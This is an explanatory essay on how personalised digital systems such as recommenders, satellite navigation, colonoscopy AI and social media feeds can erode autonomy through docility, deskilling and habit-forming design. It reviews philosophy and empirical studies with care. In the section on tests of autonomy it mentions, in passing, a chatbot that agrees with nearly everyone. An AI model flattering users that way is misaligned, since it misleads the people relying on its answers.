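# How personalised digital systems can erode human autonomy through docility, dependence and rewards for compliance

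## What it means to lose autonomy to a digital system

Personalised digital systems use data about a person to adjust what they show, advise, offer or pay that person. Video apps, route planners, fitness trackers and chatbots all do this to some degree. Autonomy is, roughly, deciding and acting for reasons that are one's own and that one would still endorse on reflection. Researchers who study how people use computers have worried for some time about how such systems affect autonomy. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers in that field, lists agency and autonomy as one of four areas of risk, along with identity, relationships and the making of meaning.

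The worry is mostly about small decisions. A woman remembers that a friend praised a documentary, so she looks it up in a video app and watches it. Some months later she opens the app with no title in mind and picks something from the top row of suggestions. Later still she lets the next video start by itself, and her only choice is not to stop it. Nobody took the decision away from her, and each step saved her some effort. Yet what she watches now depends largely on how the app ranks videos, which depends on what the company has set the software to maximise. A driver who no longer looks at road signs, or an office worker who sends whatever reply the mail program has drafted, has gone through much the same sequence.

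It is less obvious that she has lost anything, since she may be seeing better films. Judging whether she has requires a clearer idea of autonomy, and philosophers have two main ones.

### Endorsement, options and independence

In his 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. Someone can want to check their phone and also wish not to act on that desire. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to lead to action. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare describes his best-known example, the unwilling addict, who wants both to take a drug and not to take it, and wants the second desire to prevail. If the addict takes the drug anyway, the action comes from a desire that the addict disowns. A "wanton" addict has the same conflict but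 no preference about which desire prevails.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explain that later writers adopted Frankfurt's account of free will as a model of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin and John Christman did much of the reworking. One difficulty they faced, described in the encyclopedia's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), is that "identifying" with a desire is ambiguous. If it means admitting that the desire is one's own, even an addict can do that. If it means approving of the desire, hardly anyone with ordinary faults counts as autonomous. In 1988, Dworkin replaced the requirement of identification with the capacity to ask whether one identifies with a desire.

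The harder problem is a regress. If somebody has manipulated a person's desires, the same manipulation may have shaped her judgement of those desires, and a third layer of judgement is no safer. This problem applies particularly to personalised systems, because months with a feed could alter both a person's taste and the standards by which she judges it. Christman responded by looking at the desire's history, asking how she came to have it and whether she would have resisted that process had she paid attention to it.

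Frankfurt also notes, in a passage people tend to forget, that a person can feel the lack of free will even when desires at both levels agree, if the agreement is "not his own doing but only a happy chance" (quoted in course notes at Pomona College). A viewer whose feed happens to bring her the films she would have endorsed is in a similar position.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz described the autonomous person as part author of their own life. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, list his three conditions for autonomy as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, which means freedom from coercion and manipulation by other people. The chapter *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* calls this account deeply relational. A person's autonomy, on this account, depends partly on what others are doing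 to them, however well that person's desires fit together.

The two accounts give different answers in a case like this. After long thought, a man signs a two-year contract that lets a coaching app control his evenings. The app decides what he eats, which messages he answers and when he sleeps. The company can change the rules as it likes, and he cannot leave the contract early. He understands all this, and whenever he thinks it over he is glad he signed. He governs himself on Frankfurt's account, because he endorses the desires that move him, but not on Raz's, at least in the evenings, because he has almost no options left and is subject to the company's will.

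Philosophers call this the dispute over substantive independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main objection to requiring such independence is that "autonomous" would then apply only to ways of life that a particular theorist finds acceptable, and would exclude a person who freely and rationally chose to live under somebody's authority. Defenders reply that a person whose preferences formed under constraint is not autonomous, however voluntary the original choice. Both points seem partly right. For digital systems, the sensible course is to keep endorsement as the definition of autonomy and to treat narrowed options or hidden influence as a reason to distrust an endorsement that the system itself may have produced.

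People who lose autonomy usually lose it in only one part of their lives. A smoker who cannot quit is still autonomous in general. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) applies this idea to decision-support software. A doctor or judge can lose autonomy in the field where the software helps but keep it everywhere else. The paper also divides autonomy into competence, meaning the abilities required for good judgement, and authenticity, meaning that the person acts on their own values. A system can damage one without damaging the other.

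### Docility and the belief that one can manage

The most useful source on why people accept a system's guidance so readily is a paper about evolution, Herbert Simon's *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990). Simon wanted to explain how people could evolve to make sacrifices for strangers. His answer rested on docility, which he used in its dictionary sense of being "disposed to be taught", meaning ready to accept what others teach without checking it first.

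Simon thought docility enormously beneficial. Nobody has the time or knowledge to test every belief. People avoid hot stoves without ever having touched one, and many cut down on cholesterol without reviewing the medical evidence or being competent to do so. In his model a person who does not learn from others has, on average, *X* children. A docile person has *X* + *d*, where *d* is the gain from skills and approved behaviour picked up from others. Society then also teaches docile people some behaviour that costs them *c* children and benefits the population at large. If a share *p* of the population is docile and each of them contributes *b* children to the population, the averages become:

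- docile: *X* + *d* − *c* + *bp*
- not docile: *X* + *bp*

Everyone receives *bp*, so the net advantage of being docile is *d* − *c*. Docility spreads as long as *d* is larger than *c*, even though some of what docile people learn is against their interests, which Simon called a "tax".

Simon gave two reasons why docile people do not accept only the teaching that benefits them. They can distinguish only very imperfectly between teaching that serves them and teaching that leaves them worse off. And the effort of examining each piece of advice would cancel out much of the benefit of docility.

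Simon was writing about societies and genes, so applying his model to a company extends it, but the structure carries over well. A user gains something by following an app's suggestions, the company takes something back in attention, money or steered choices, and the user cannot easily tell which suggestions serve the user and which serve the company. The model's limit on how much can be taken does not carry over. In Simon's model, docile people become fewer if the tax exceeds the gain, so over generations no society can keep taking more from them than it gives. The nearest equivalent for an app is that users leave, but to leave for that reason they would have to notice what the company takes.

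Docility concerns trust in a source, whereas perceived self-efficacy, a term the psychologist Albert Bandura introduced in 1977, is a person's belief about whether they can carry out the actions a task demands. Bandura distinguished it from the belief that the actions would work. A student may be sure that ten hours of revision would earn a pass but doubt that she can sit through them. He traced self-efficacy to people's own successes and failures, which count most, and to watching others, encouragement, and bodily signs such as a racing heart. People with low self-efficacy tend to avoid a task or give up on it early, which partly makes their belief true.

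A system that does a task for someone can distort their sense of their own ability in either direction. Someone who never attempts the task alone has no successes to draw on and may come to feel unable to do it. If they succeed with the system's help, they may credit their own skill and feel more able than a test would show. Perceived self-efficacy and real ability therefore need to be measured separately.

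In *Augmented Humanity*, Peter Bryant (2021) draws on social cognitive psychology, which Bandura founded, and on behavioural theories of problem-solving, in which Simon is the central figure. He examines people and artificial agents who work together so closely that they act as one agent. The two partners differ greatly in speed and range, and Bryant fears that one will dominate. He asks how people can work this closely with machines and remain "genuinely autonomous in reasoning, belief, and choice", and how institutions can use artificial capabilities fully while avoiding extremes of "digitalized docility, dependence, and domination". He expects some people to resist and cling to their old assumptions, while others may feel overwhelmed and surrender to whatever the digital system determines.

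Bryant objects to "extremes" of docility, not to docility as such, and he notes that modern societies have long faced the same problem with their citizens. He describes the book as largely conceptual and prospective, occasionally speculative, and "not yet fully elaborated or tested". It is a good source of hypotheses but offers no findings, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

### How a personalised system works

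*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on social robots, defines personalisation more narrowly than everyday use does, distinguishing it from customisation and adaptation. A user who picks a robot's voice from a menu is customising it. A robot that lowers its voice in a noisy room is adapting, as it would for anybody. Personalisation requires a user model, a stored and changing representation of one individual from which the system infers how to behave. Users who customise a robot know what they have changed, whereas a personalising system often changes its behaviour without explicit instruction from the user. According to the paper, real systems mix all three.

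For the woman with the video app, the process runs as a loop:

1. The app records what she plays, how long she stays, what she scrolls past and at what hour.
2. From her record and other people's, it predicts how likely she is to click on each available video.
3. It puts the videos in order, with the highest expected value to the operator on top.
4. It observes what she does with the list.
5. It updates its model of her, and the next list starts from the new model.

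AIhub's *AI and human autonomy* (2020), a summary of research at the University of Bristol, says that a typical recommender aims to maximise the expected click-through rate, the share of displayed items that people click. Suppose a user opens an app to find out how to mend a bicycle. The system estimates a 20% chance that she will click a repair video and a 30% chance that she will click a comedy clip (the figures are invented). If every click is worth the same to the company, the system puts the comedy clip first. When she clicks it, the system raises its estimate for comedy and ranks the repair video lower the next day.

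The app records a click the same way whether the user was glad to see the item or regretted clicking on it. Clicks also partly reflect how the system ordered the items, since users can only click on what the app displays and they click more on whatever comes first. The Bristol researchers warned that this feedback could steer people away from what benefits them and reinforce compulsive habits. Their warning is based on a theoretical model, which shows how the harm could arise but not how often it does. Operators can also collect feedback through ratings or surveys, which reflect more closely what users value.

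A system's model of its user can be wrong in ways that affect the user's autonomy. Andriella and colleagues observe that a system with little data about a new user may fall back on stereotypes. If it has a lot of old data, it may keep treating people as they were before they changed, so that someone who has decided to drink less still gets alcohol offers based on their old habits.

A digital system can influence a choice through recommendation, persuasion or rewards for compliance, which are easy to tell apart on a route planner. Listing the motorway first is recommendation. It changes which options the driver notices, but not the roads or the driver's opinion of them. Telling the driver that the motorway is safer is persuasion, because it is meant to change what the driver believes or wants. Offering ten loyalty points for taking the motorway is a reward for compliance, and it changes what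 the option is worth. The Bristol researchers instead list trading, nudging, coercion and deception. Deception is persuasion by false belief, and a reward becomes closer to coercion when the person cannot do without it. Most commercial products combine several of these kinds of influence.

A shift happens by design when the operator builds or tunes the system to produce it, as when a company sets total viewing time as the target and viewing time goes up. It happens by default when it is a side effect of convenience, as when some drivers who use a mapping app forget the streets, even though nobody at the company wanted them to. Automatic optimisation blurs the line because engineers choose the target but not how the software reaches it. If a system tuned for clicks shows late-night users things they click on and later regret, the operator intended the clicks but not the regret. Once the operator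 has seen the regret in its own data and kept the setting, it is no longer fair to say the regret happened by default. The loss to the user may be the same either way, but who should fix it depends on whether it happened by design or by default.

### Four tests

Arguments about autonomy and technology easily become arguments about taste. Four questions, each based on part of the accounts above, connect these arguments to evidence.

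The change test is whether the system changed a person's choice. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to use the system or not, or to use different versions of it, and then compare what the groups do. Without random assignment, it is hard to separate cause from selection. For example, people who watch a lot of political video may have got their strong views from the feed, or may have held them already. But experiments measure averages, which can hide a large effect on a few people, and the control group still lives among users of the system. A changed choice also does not prove harm, since a good argument changes choices too.

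On the definition adopted here, the most important test is whether the person would endorse the change if shown both the change and how it came about. This endorsement test comes from Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman. Evidence can come from what people say once researchers tell them, whether they reverse the decision, or what they would give up to limit the system. All of this evidence is imperfect, because people rationalise, and those who have used a system for years may judge it by standards it helped to form. Answers given before the habit set in, or after a break from it, deserve more trust.

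The withdrawal test measures dependence, which means that a person does worse, or feels unable to act, once the system is gone. Doing worse and feeling unable are different findings, for the reasons Bandura's work suggests, and a study that measures only one may mislead about the other. Everybody does worse at long division without a calculator, so it is more informative to compare people without the system to how they did before they had it, or to similar people who never had it. Raz's condition about options is relevant here because a person who cannot manage without a system no longer has the option of leaving it.

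The final test is whether the person is aware of the influence. Manipulation often depends on concealment, so Raz's demand for independence leads to this test. Knowing in general that "the algorithm" ranks things is less useful than knowing that a particular item appears first because somebody paid for it, or that a chatbot agrees with nearly everyone. However, awareness does not remove an influence, since people who know that an advertisement is an advertisement still buy the product.

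The tests can give different results for the same case. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to end a relationship and follows the answer may know exactly what they are doing and still regret it later. Researchers have begun to measure such patterns in real conversations.

### When following is reasonable

A critic can fairly reply that this treats good sense as a problem. People have always relied on sources they could not check, such as doctors, maps and older relatives. If a source is more reliable than one's own judgement, it is rational to defer to it, meaning to go with its answer on a particular decision. A person who insisted on working everything out alone would be worse off and hardly freer. Simon goes further and argues that accepting guidance without full evaluation is integral to how docility benefits people, so a demand to check everything would destroy the benefit.

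The critic is right about deference in general, and none of the four tests counts deference in itself as a loss. But the argument depends on the source being reliable for the person's own ends. The working paper *Simon's Selection Theory* identifies as critical Simon's assumption that social organisations know better than individuals. For a commercial system, the argument also requires that the system use its better knowledge for the user's benefit. A recommender can predict clicks extremely reliably and still be a poor guide to how to spend an evening. The endorsement test checks for this mismatch between accurate prediction and the user's own ends, which a measure of accuracy alone would miss.

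Reasonable trust also includes some sense of when to stop trusting. Buijsman and colleagues compare AI systems with older tools. A cracked shovel looks and feels wrong, and radiologists learn how scans can fail, so they pause a scan when the patient does not hold their breath. Most AI systems give no such signal, and a wrong answer can come with a high confidence rating. Users have a general idea of how good the system is but little to tell them whether it is right in a particular case, so they follow it when they should not and ignore it when they should follow it. Other people also consult the doctor or map in the critic's argument, so its mistakes become common knowledge, whereas a personalised answer may be seen by only one person.

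Buijsman and colleagues concede to the critic that a programmer who can no longer write code unaided, but who writes better code with an assistant than they ever did alone, may have lost nothing that matters, because people often give up autonomy in one task to gain it over larger goals. They worry more about people losing control over their decisions and values. Suppose a driver cannot cross town without satellite navigation, but knows this and would make the same trade again. That driver fails the withdrawal test but passes the tests of endorsement and awareness. Whether the driver has lost some autonomy or only a skill depends partly on which of the driver's abilities have weakened.

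## Skills that fade when a machine helps

Drivers who rely on satellite navigation may get worse at finding their own way, and doctors who use AI to look for growths in the bowel may get worse at spotting them unaided. This loss of skill, usually called deskilling, would happen by default, because people get less practice at the part of a task that a machine takes over. The evidence for deskilling is weaker than its reputation suggests, particularly the evidence that the loss lasts.

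### Satellite navigation and the mental map

People navigate unaided in two main ways. They can learn where landmarks lie in relation to each other and build a mental map, which lets them work out a detour. This depends on the hippocampus, a brain region that also handles memory for events. Or they can learn a chain of responses, such as turning left at the church and right at the next corner. This method suits familiar routes but is rigid, and it depends on the caudate nucleus, which also supports habits.

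Turn-by-turn directions closely resemble the chain of responses. The driver hears "turn left in 500 metres" and turns left, without having to notice the water tower or keep track of which way the car is facing. A guided trip therefore gives little practice in building a mental map. In an experiment by Ishikawa and colleagues, people walked six routes using GPS, using a paper map, or from memory after an experimenter had led them round once. At the end of each route, they pointed back towards the start and drew the route. The GPS group did worse at both tasks than the group that had followed the experimenter.

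That experiment shows that guided people learn less about the places they pass through. Deskilling is the stronger claim that years of guidance make people worse at learning new places even with the device switched off. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested this with 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove at least four days a week in Montreal. They interviewed the drivers to estimate each one's lifetime hours of GPS use, then tested them in two virtual mazes.

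In one maze, twelve paths led out from a central platform, with mountains, trees and pyramids in the distance. Participants saw the paths two at a time and learned which of each pair led to an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. Participants who had learned that the object lay slightly to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but those who had learned to go left on seeing the pyramids chose the wrong path. After the other maze, participants drew a map from memory and scored points for each landmark they included and each one they placed correctly.

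Drivers with more GPS hours did slightly worse on the first trial with new pairs and on the map (a correlation of −0.22 for each), and they noticed slightly fewer landmarks (−0.26). A correlation of −0.22 means that GPS hours account for about 5% of the variation in scores. Lifetime GPS hours had no clear relation to how quickly people learned either maze.

About three years later, 13 of the 50 came back. Those who had used GPS more since then had declined more at drawing the map (−0.52) and on the second trial with new pairs (−0.68). With so few people, these figures are very imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the second runs from −0.91 to −0.10. Across both parts of the study, Dahmani and Bohbot report 55 correlations between GPS habits and maze scores. The interval excludes zero in 16 of them, and all 16 link heavier or more dependent GPS use to worse navigation. That consistency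 is some evidence of a link, although many of the measures overlap.

It is harder to say whether GPS caused the decline. Dahmani and Bohbot argue that if poor navigators had turned to GPS to compensate, heavy users would rate their own sense of direction as low, and they did not. But self-rated sense of direction was a poor guide to ability in this sample. It had no clear relation to any score in the map-drawing maze, and in the other maze people who rated themselves highly learned faster but made more mistakes once the pairs changed. Some drivers could already have been bad at mental maps without knowing it. In the follow-up, the equivalent check produced an interval from −0.92 to 0.98, which is too wide to rule out almost any relationship. The researchers themselves warn against strong conclusions.

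A later meta-analysis, *GPS use and navigation ability* (2024), by Miola, Muffato and colleagues, pooled 18 studies. GPS use correlated at −0.18 with knowledge of the environment and −0.25 with self-rated sense of direction, but had no clear relation to wayfinding (success in reaching a destination). The sense-of-direction result weakens the Montreal argument, because across studies frequent users do tend to consider themselves poor navigators. Miola and colleagues suspect that weak navigators rely more on GPS and that relying on it makes their navigation worse.

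Experiments have not yet settled the matter. Six experiments in the review compared how well people knew an area after navigating it with GPS or by another method. GPS users did worse in two, better in two and about the same in two. In one of the experiments where they did better, they could keep using the device during the test. Most of the wayfinding experiments also tested people with the GPS on, so they did not measure dependence. In the exception, by Fajnerová and colleagues, people wore glasses with a navigation display for about three hours a week over three months. Their wayfinding did not change significantly, but the reviewers rated the study at high risk of bias.

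People probably learn less about a route when a device guides them along it. A lasting loss of the ability to learn new places is plausible, but the evidence is mostly correlations and a follow-up of 13 people.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Detection software analyses the video as the doctor works and marks possible polyps, the general term for such growths.

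The software does improve detection while it is on, by about 8 percentage points in a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials. The gain may be smaller in routine practice. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, a news item from the American Gastroenterological Association, reports a rise of 4 points at US veterans' facilities that adopted the software, in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies.

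Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied what happens to the same doctors when the software is off. Four Polish centres had installed it in late 2021 for a trial in which it was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before installation and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

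Before the doctors began using the software, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that over-reliance on the AI was part of the cause.

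A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about the same length. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The new patients may also have differed from the earlier ones in ways that age and sex do not capture. The fall was largest at the centre that started with the highest rate, 39.7%, as one would expect if that rate had been high partly by chance.

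The results from the days with AI add to the doubt. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was below their unaided rate before the software arrived, though the difference was not statistically significant. Software that normally raises detection should have lifted them above their old rate if nothing else had changed. The data fit two explanations. Changes in the patients or the pace of work may have lowered detection on all days, or, as Budzyń and colleagues prefer to think, the doctors had become worse and the software made up only part of the loss. They add that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group were already affected by using it.

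Lack of practice also does not easily explain such a quick fall. The doctors had on average more than 27 years of experience, and they still did 648 examinations without AI in the later period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when the software was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which doctors reading breast X-rays detected less when they expected computer support. If this explanation is right, the doctors had changed how they paid attention and could perhaps change back fairly quickly.

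A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Mori is also an author of the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so its figures below can be compared with the Polish ones only in direction, not in size.

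| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's odds of finding a polyp changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The fall in Poland corresponds to a ratio of 0.69. A lasting loss that large therefore looks unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one remains possible.

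Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in design that might reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may fade once the software is gone. The experienced Norwegians may also have paid the software little attention and never come to rely on it, since it gave them no measurable benefit. In the less experienced group, some did very few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14), and nearly two years of ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

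Ordinary learning also makes the results of a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues harder to interpret. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, some with the software and some without. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, while those who started with low rates showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls this "the first robust evidence" that long-term use does not deskill. That claim is too strong for a study done at a single centre by a team that included developers of the software, and the editorial mentions both limits. The editorial also contrasts the result with a fall in detection rates in Poland "especially among less experienced endoscopists", although all the Polish doctors were highly experienced.

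*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the studies of deskilling inconsistent, which seems fair. The Polish result is a reason to run the randomised trial its authors ask for, but it would be too early to tell patients that AI has made their doctors worse.

### Whether a lost skill is lost autonomy

Even if both kinds of skill do fade, people have not necessarily become less autonomous. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with the chatbot Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains GPS. They count this as deskilling but not as disempowerment. They define people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not match their values. Losing a skill is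 therefore disempowering only if the skill was integral to forming accurate beliefs, making one's own value judgements or acting on one's values.

There is some evidence that navigation aids help people travel more. Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, surveyed 895 drivers aged 65 and over. Those who used GPS drove about 6,900 miles a year, against about 5,500 for those who did not. Among drivers who did badly on a test of spatial orientation, GPS users also drove more. People who drive a lot have more reason to get a GPS, so this does not prove that the device led anyone to drive more. But an older man who visits his daughter in another city because he trusts the directions has gained an option that matters to him, and this seems to outweigh the loss of a mental map he never builds.

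The star example is convincing partly because GPS rarely fails and a motorist can catch its mistakes in other ways, such as by reading road signs. Dahmani and Bohbot describe a riskier case, the Inuit of northern Canada, who have traditionally navigated by wind, snowdrift patterns and the sky. GPS gives them the most direct line between two points, which is often not the safest one, and a breakdown far from home can be fatal. A hunter who can no longer read the snow has lost a backup for when the device fails, and also a way to judge whether its route is safe, which is needed on every trip, even when the GPS works.

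Colonoscopy is more like the hunter's case than the motorist's. The software marks harmless growths as well as dangerous ones, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports an increase of 11% to 39% in removals of growths that were not precancerous. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, another review, warns that such removals can bring extra costs and anxiety without preventing cancer. So the doctor has to judge each mark. The software also misses some growths, and only a doctor who is still searching will find those. Seeing accurately therefore still requires the skill of unaided detection when the AI is on, and losing that skill would fall under the exception that Sharma and colleagues allow. However, the patient would bear most of the harm, and it would affect their health more than their autonomy.

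These cases show a limitation of their definition. It concerns what happens to a person in a given situation, and they say explicitly that it is not about capacities. A driver with a working GPS therefore counts as fully empowered until it fails. But autonomy over a lifetime also depends on what people could do if circumstances changed, for instance if a supplier raised its prices or a hospital wanted to drop a poor product. Demanding that people keep every old skill would be excessive, so it is more sensible to ask how likely the aid is to fail, how bad that would be, and whether anybody nearby still has the skill.

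People can also endorse the trade only if they know what they are giving up, and they seem to be poor judges of that. In Montreal, drivers' ratings of their own sense of direction barely predicted how well they did in the mazes. Morrissey and colleagues found that older drivers who used GPS more often rated their orientation lower but did no worse on objective tests. Some people may have lost a skill without noticing, and others may think they need a device when they could manage quite well without it.

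### Remedies

Experts responding to the Polish study called for regular practice without AI, along with training and monitoring of doctors' performance, according to the technology news site The Decoder. None of the colonoscopy studies tested such a programme directly. The Polish doctors were already working without the software on many days and their detection fell anyway, so if AI was the cause, alternating days did not protect them. Doctors may need unaided sessions in which someone checks what they missed, to give them a reason to search as hard as they used to.

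A complete break from the software looks somewhat more promising, since the experienced Norwegian doctors were close to their original rate after they stopped using it. But this shows recovery only if their skill had declined while they were using AI, and nobody measured their unaided performance during that period.

Researchers have tried changing the directions that navigation systems give. In one experiment from the meta-analysis, Münzer and colleagues compared turn-by-turn guidance with displays based on a map or a compass. People with the map or compass learned the layout of the area better but made more wrong turns. Smaller additions may not be enough. Yüksel, Boogaart and Weisberg (2025), in *This is not the way*, gave people in virtual reality compass-like cues about their overall direction and found no improvement in what they learned about the environment. Dahmani and Bohbot suggest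 including landmarks in the spoken instructions, which would at least give drivers a reason to look at their surroundings.

How people use GPS may also matter. *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) found that people who used GPS to orient themselves scored higher on a map task. These people also reported being more dependent on GPS. The study was not an experiment, so it cannot show that using GPS this way would help others.

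## Social media feeds and use that people would rather cut

A driver and the company behind a navigation app usually both want the driver to arrive. The aims of a social media user and the company behind the feed can differ more easily, and many users say they spend longer scrolling than they would like. Researchers can test that complaint by comparing how much people use a feed with how much use they choose in advance.

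### How a feed ranks posts

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes how a typical feed works. The platform first removes or flags posts that break its rules. Its software then picks about 500 posts that might interest a particular user from the possibly millions that remain. It predicts how she would respond to each one and combines the predictions into a score. A last step adjusts the order so that, for example, a single account does not fill the top of the screen.

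Brown quotes a simplified scoring formula from a guide by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray:

score = P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × expected viewing time − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

Here P(like) is the predicted probability that the user will like the post, and so on. To take invented figures, suppose the system predicts a 30% chance that she will like a friend's holiday photo, a 5% chance that she will comment on it and a 1% chance that she will share it. For an angry political post, the chances are 10%, 15% and 5%. If viewing time is the same and no penalties apply, the photo scores 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.55 and the political post scores 0.10 + 0.45 + 0.50 = 1.05. The political post appears first, although she is three times as likely to like the photo.

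The negative terms show that platforms do not rank by engagement alone. But the positive terms all measure behaviour, and viewing time is as ambiguous as clicks. If Brown stops at a video for twelve seconds, he may have enjoyed it, hated it or been talking to his spouse. In each case, the system is likely to show him more similar videos.

### Impulse and reflection

Platforms sell advertising and earn more when people stay longer. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that unwanted use would remain a problem even if a platform cared only about its users' welfare. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it out of kindness, though the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away.

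Their model divides the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead, and in the model its preferences count as the user's real ones. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to continue. After each item there is also some chance that system 2 is satisfied, after which further items are worth nothing to it.

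In a hypothetical example, a woman wants to watch ten videos on average. Each is worth 1.5 units to her until she has had enough, and each takes time that would be worth 1 unit to her if she spent it on something else. If the chance that a video hooks her is *p*, she watches on average *p*/(1 − *p*) more videos than she wants.

| Chance that a video hooks her | Videos watched, on average | Net value to her |
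|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | +5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | +4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | +1 |
| 0.9 | 19 | −4 |

As the videos become more gripping, she watches more and gets less out of it. In the last row she would be better off never opening the app, and because system 2 can foresee this, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

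More viewing can also be a good sign. If the platform instead finds videos that keep her interested for twice as long, so that she wants twenty of them, and the chance of being hooked is 0.5, she watches 21 and gains 9 units. A company that tracks only session length would see 19 videos in one case and 21 in the other, and would have no reason to think that one had made her worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms collect more data to tell such cases apart. They also point out that features such as autoplay do more harm with some kinds of content than with others.

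The model shows how a well-meaning company could do harm by default. It cannot show how often this happens, and it assumes that the planning self is always right, which a critic might question. Someone who plans to spend every evening learning Spanish may be too strict with herself, and the hour of silly videos may be what she needed. Evidence that people keep to their plans when they can would make the assumption more convincing.

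### The habit model and the "Digital Addiction" experiment

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, provide some. They define digital addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using an app today makes a person want to use it more later. They represent it by a stock of past use:

*S*(*t* + 1) = ρ(*S*(*t*) + *x*(*t*))

In this equation *x* is current use, *S* is the habit stock, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much carries over from one period to the next. In an invented example, ρ is 0.5 and someone spends two hours a day on social media. Her stock settles at 2, because 0.5 × (2 + 2) = 2. If she cuts down to one hour, the stock falls to 1.5, then 1.25, then 1.125, and approaches 1. Since a larger stock makes the app more attractive, cutting down should be hardest at the start.

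Habits are not necessarily bad for people. Allcott and colleagues note that a rational person can form them, for instance by learning to use a service well. The second part of their definition is a self-control problem, which a person has if she uses an app more than she would have chosen to in advance. In their model, temptation adds a fixed amount to the value of each hour of use at the moment of choice, and she ignores that amount when she plans ahead.

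To measure both parts, the researchers followed about 2,000 American adults with Android phones between March and July 2020. They counted time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which came to 153 minutes a day at the start. They assigned two treatments at random and independently of each other, so some people received both and others neither.

One treatment was a temporary bonus, offered to a quarter of the participants and announced three weeks beforehand. For three weeks, it paid $50 for every hour by which people cut their average daily use, up to $150. The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, while it ran. The bonus group still used the apps for 19 minutes less a day than the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This persistence is the evidence for habit formation. The researchers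 used it to estimate that ρ is about 0.30 over three weeks, so the habit stock fades faster than in the example above.

The other treatment gave 60% of participants a feature for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. People who reached a limit could usually get more time, but most versions of the feature made them wait and one did not allow it. The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Nobody paid participants to set limits, yet in the final weeks 78% still had limits tight enough to have restricted their earlier use. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

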